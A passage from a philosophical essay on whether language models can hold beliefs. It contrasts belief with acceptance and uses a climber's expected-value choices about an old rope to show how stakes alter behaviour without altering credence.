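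The last result is weaker evidence than it looks. To meet the standard in a way that suggests belief, a representation would have to influence many different outputs. For example, if Ines believes that her flight has left without her, this affects whom she calls, where she sleeps and what she tells her boss. The probability that she says "My flight has left" doesn't explain any of these things.

Friedman and Duede think that all four standards might still fail to separate belief from *acceptance*, which means treating something as true for a particular purpose. An electrician may accept that a cable is live while she works on it, even though she believes it is off. Beliefs should respond to evidence, but they should not change when only the practical stakes do, as acceptance can. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to put behaviour first and observe it in many situations, varying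 the evidence and the stakes.

A ranking of sentences from one context can't provide this. Rankings from more contexts wouldn't be enough either. "The rope will hold" may be more probable in a climbing story than in an accident report just because people write it more often in climbing stories. The researcher needs to vary the stakes of a decision that depends on the rope.

She also has to allow for the stakes, because changing them can change what someone does without changing what he believes. Suppose a climber is 95 per cent sure that an old rope will hold. He takes a bet that wins him £1 if it holds and costs him £5 if it breaks, because the bet has an expected value of 0.95 × £1 − 0.05 × £5 = £0.70. But he won't climb on the rope, because if a safe climb is worth 10 to him and a fall −1,000, climbing has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5. A single credence explains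 both choices, even though he seems to trust the rope only when he bets.

If he also refused the £1 bet whenever he stood near a cliff, with no new evidence about the rope and nothing else at risk, that credence would no longer explain his choices. The researcher would then have reason to suspect acceptance. She could give a model the same choices, but to interpret what it chose she would need to know both what it wants and what it believes. Davidson turned to decision theory to address this problem.
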